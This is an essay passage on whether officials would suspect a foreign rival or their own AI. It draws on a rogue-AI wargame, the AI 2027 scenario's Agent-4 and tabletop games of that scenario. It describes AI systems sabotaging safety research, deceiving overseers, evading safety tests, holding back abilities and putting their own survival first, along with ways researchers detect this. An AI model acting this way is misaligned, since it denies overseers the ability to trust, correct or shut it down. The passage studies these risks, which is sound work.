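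Once they knew that an AI was responsible, players in all four runs wanted to attack it but were unsure how, with ideas ranging from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and wanted a private channel to Beijing set up in advance. But they still saw other states as threats, and worried that China or another country would take advantage of the chaos.

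In every run, at least some players responded to the rogue agents by arguing that the country would need AI to defend itagainst such attacks, and they wanted plans for developing it quickly. Some also suggested asking AI companies to help analyse the agents, since the companies have most of the expertise. That is sensible, but one of those companies might have built the agents and would then have a reason to blame somebody else.

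The exercise shows that people with relevant experience can take the idea of a rogue AI seriously while also suspecting a foreign rival. There is no count of how many players blamed whom, and players at an exercise about advanced AI were probably readier to think of a rogue one than officials would be during a real attack. The organisers also revealed the answer, so we can't tell whether the players would have reached it themselves. Above all, the agents were attacking openly, so the players did not have to decide whether to give up an AI that was serving them well.

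### The committee's vote in *AI 2027*

The fictional officials in *AI 2027* have to decide whether to suspect the enemy's AI or their own. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in 2025. In it, an American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to build better ones, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows close behind. The story includes most of the ways suspicion might be misdirected.

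The president in the story suspects his own AI. He is used to people who flatter him and later betray him, and he wonders whether the machines are doing the same. OpenBrain assures him that they are obedient, and the government stays focused on China. A small group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue, but the intelligence agencies mainly fear that it would escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary.

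The search for traitors inside OpenBrain also goes wrong. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreign staff, people with suspect politics and, for fear of leaks, people who sympathise with AI safety. It misses a spy who is not a Chinese national, and loses some of the staff most likely to notice that the AI is misaligned. Later, partly because it fears Chinese hackers, OpenBrain puts its newest system, Agent-4, in charge of the company's computer security, even though Agent-4 is the AI that most needs watching.

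In September 2027 the company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. It does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, and the probes are known to give false alarms. The researchers want to shelve Agent-4 and return to its predecessor. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

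In *AI 2027*, somebody leaks the researchers' memo, and a committee of company leaders and government officials decides whether to keep using Agent-4. In one of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. The company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and leaders ignore the memos that follow. Agent-4 designs a successor, America's lead grows to three months, and China offers large concessions in return for a pause. The company's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Fear of losing does not fully explain their position, because by then they are defending the prospect of victory, which may be as hard to give up as safety.

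In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, because of public pressure and its own fear of misalignment. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but stops its copies from sharing a memory, brings in outside experts and questions isolated copies about their past work. The copies contradict one another, which exposes the deception clearly enough for the company to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay.

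When DeepCent hears that Agent-4 has been found to be treacherous, it suspects that its own model has the same fault, although no enemy has tampered with either AI. DeepCent is right to suspect its own model, but the Chinese are afraid of falling further behind, so they discount the warning and their government persuades itself to accept a quick remedy.

The scenario presents its first ending as the one that seemed most plausible to its writers, and its second as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. This is evidence that some well-informed people find the discounting thesis convincing, but the story cannot confirm the thesis, because its writers decided how everyone would vote. The vote was also close enough that the decision would have gone the other way if two committee members had switched sides.

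### Playing the scenario

The *AI 2027* team also runs its scenario as a game, in which players can make choices that differ from those in the written version. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players, including a president, his chief of staff and one person representing everybody working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler played the AI, whose values were set by a roll of the dice. His AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival before the good of humanity. Because chance sets the AI's values, the other players cannot safely assume that it is loyal or that it is treacherous.

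Players of games like this have described both kinds of error. In one game, American companies' safety tests missed a power-seeking AI because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided. In another, the Western side's AI was aligned but kept holding back its abilities. The other Western players were horrified and thought it was misaligned. The person playing it later explained that it had been trying to make the transition to advanced AI go smoothly.

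The second game is a rare example of people suspecting their own side's AI because of what it did, with no foreign owner and no sign of tampering. Their suspicion was wrong. Real officials might react differently, since a player who wrongly shuts down an AI loses only a game. Such games show what their players and designers find plausible. People are also more likely to write about a surprising session than a dull one, so a few anecdotes are not enough to estimate how often players keep an AI they have reason to distrust.
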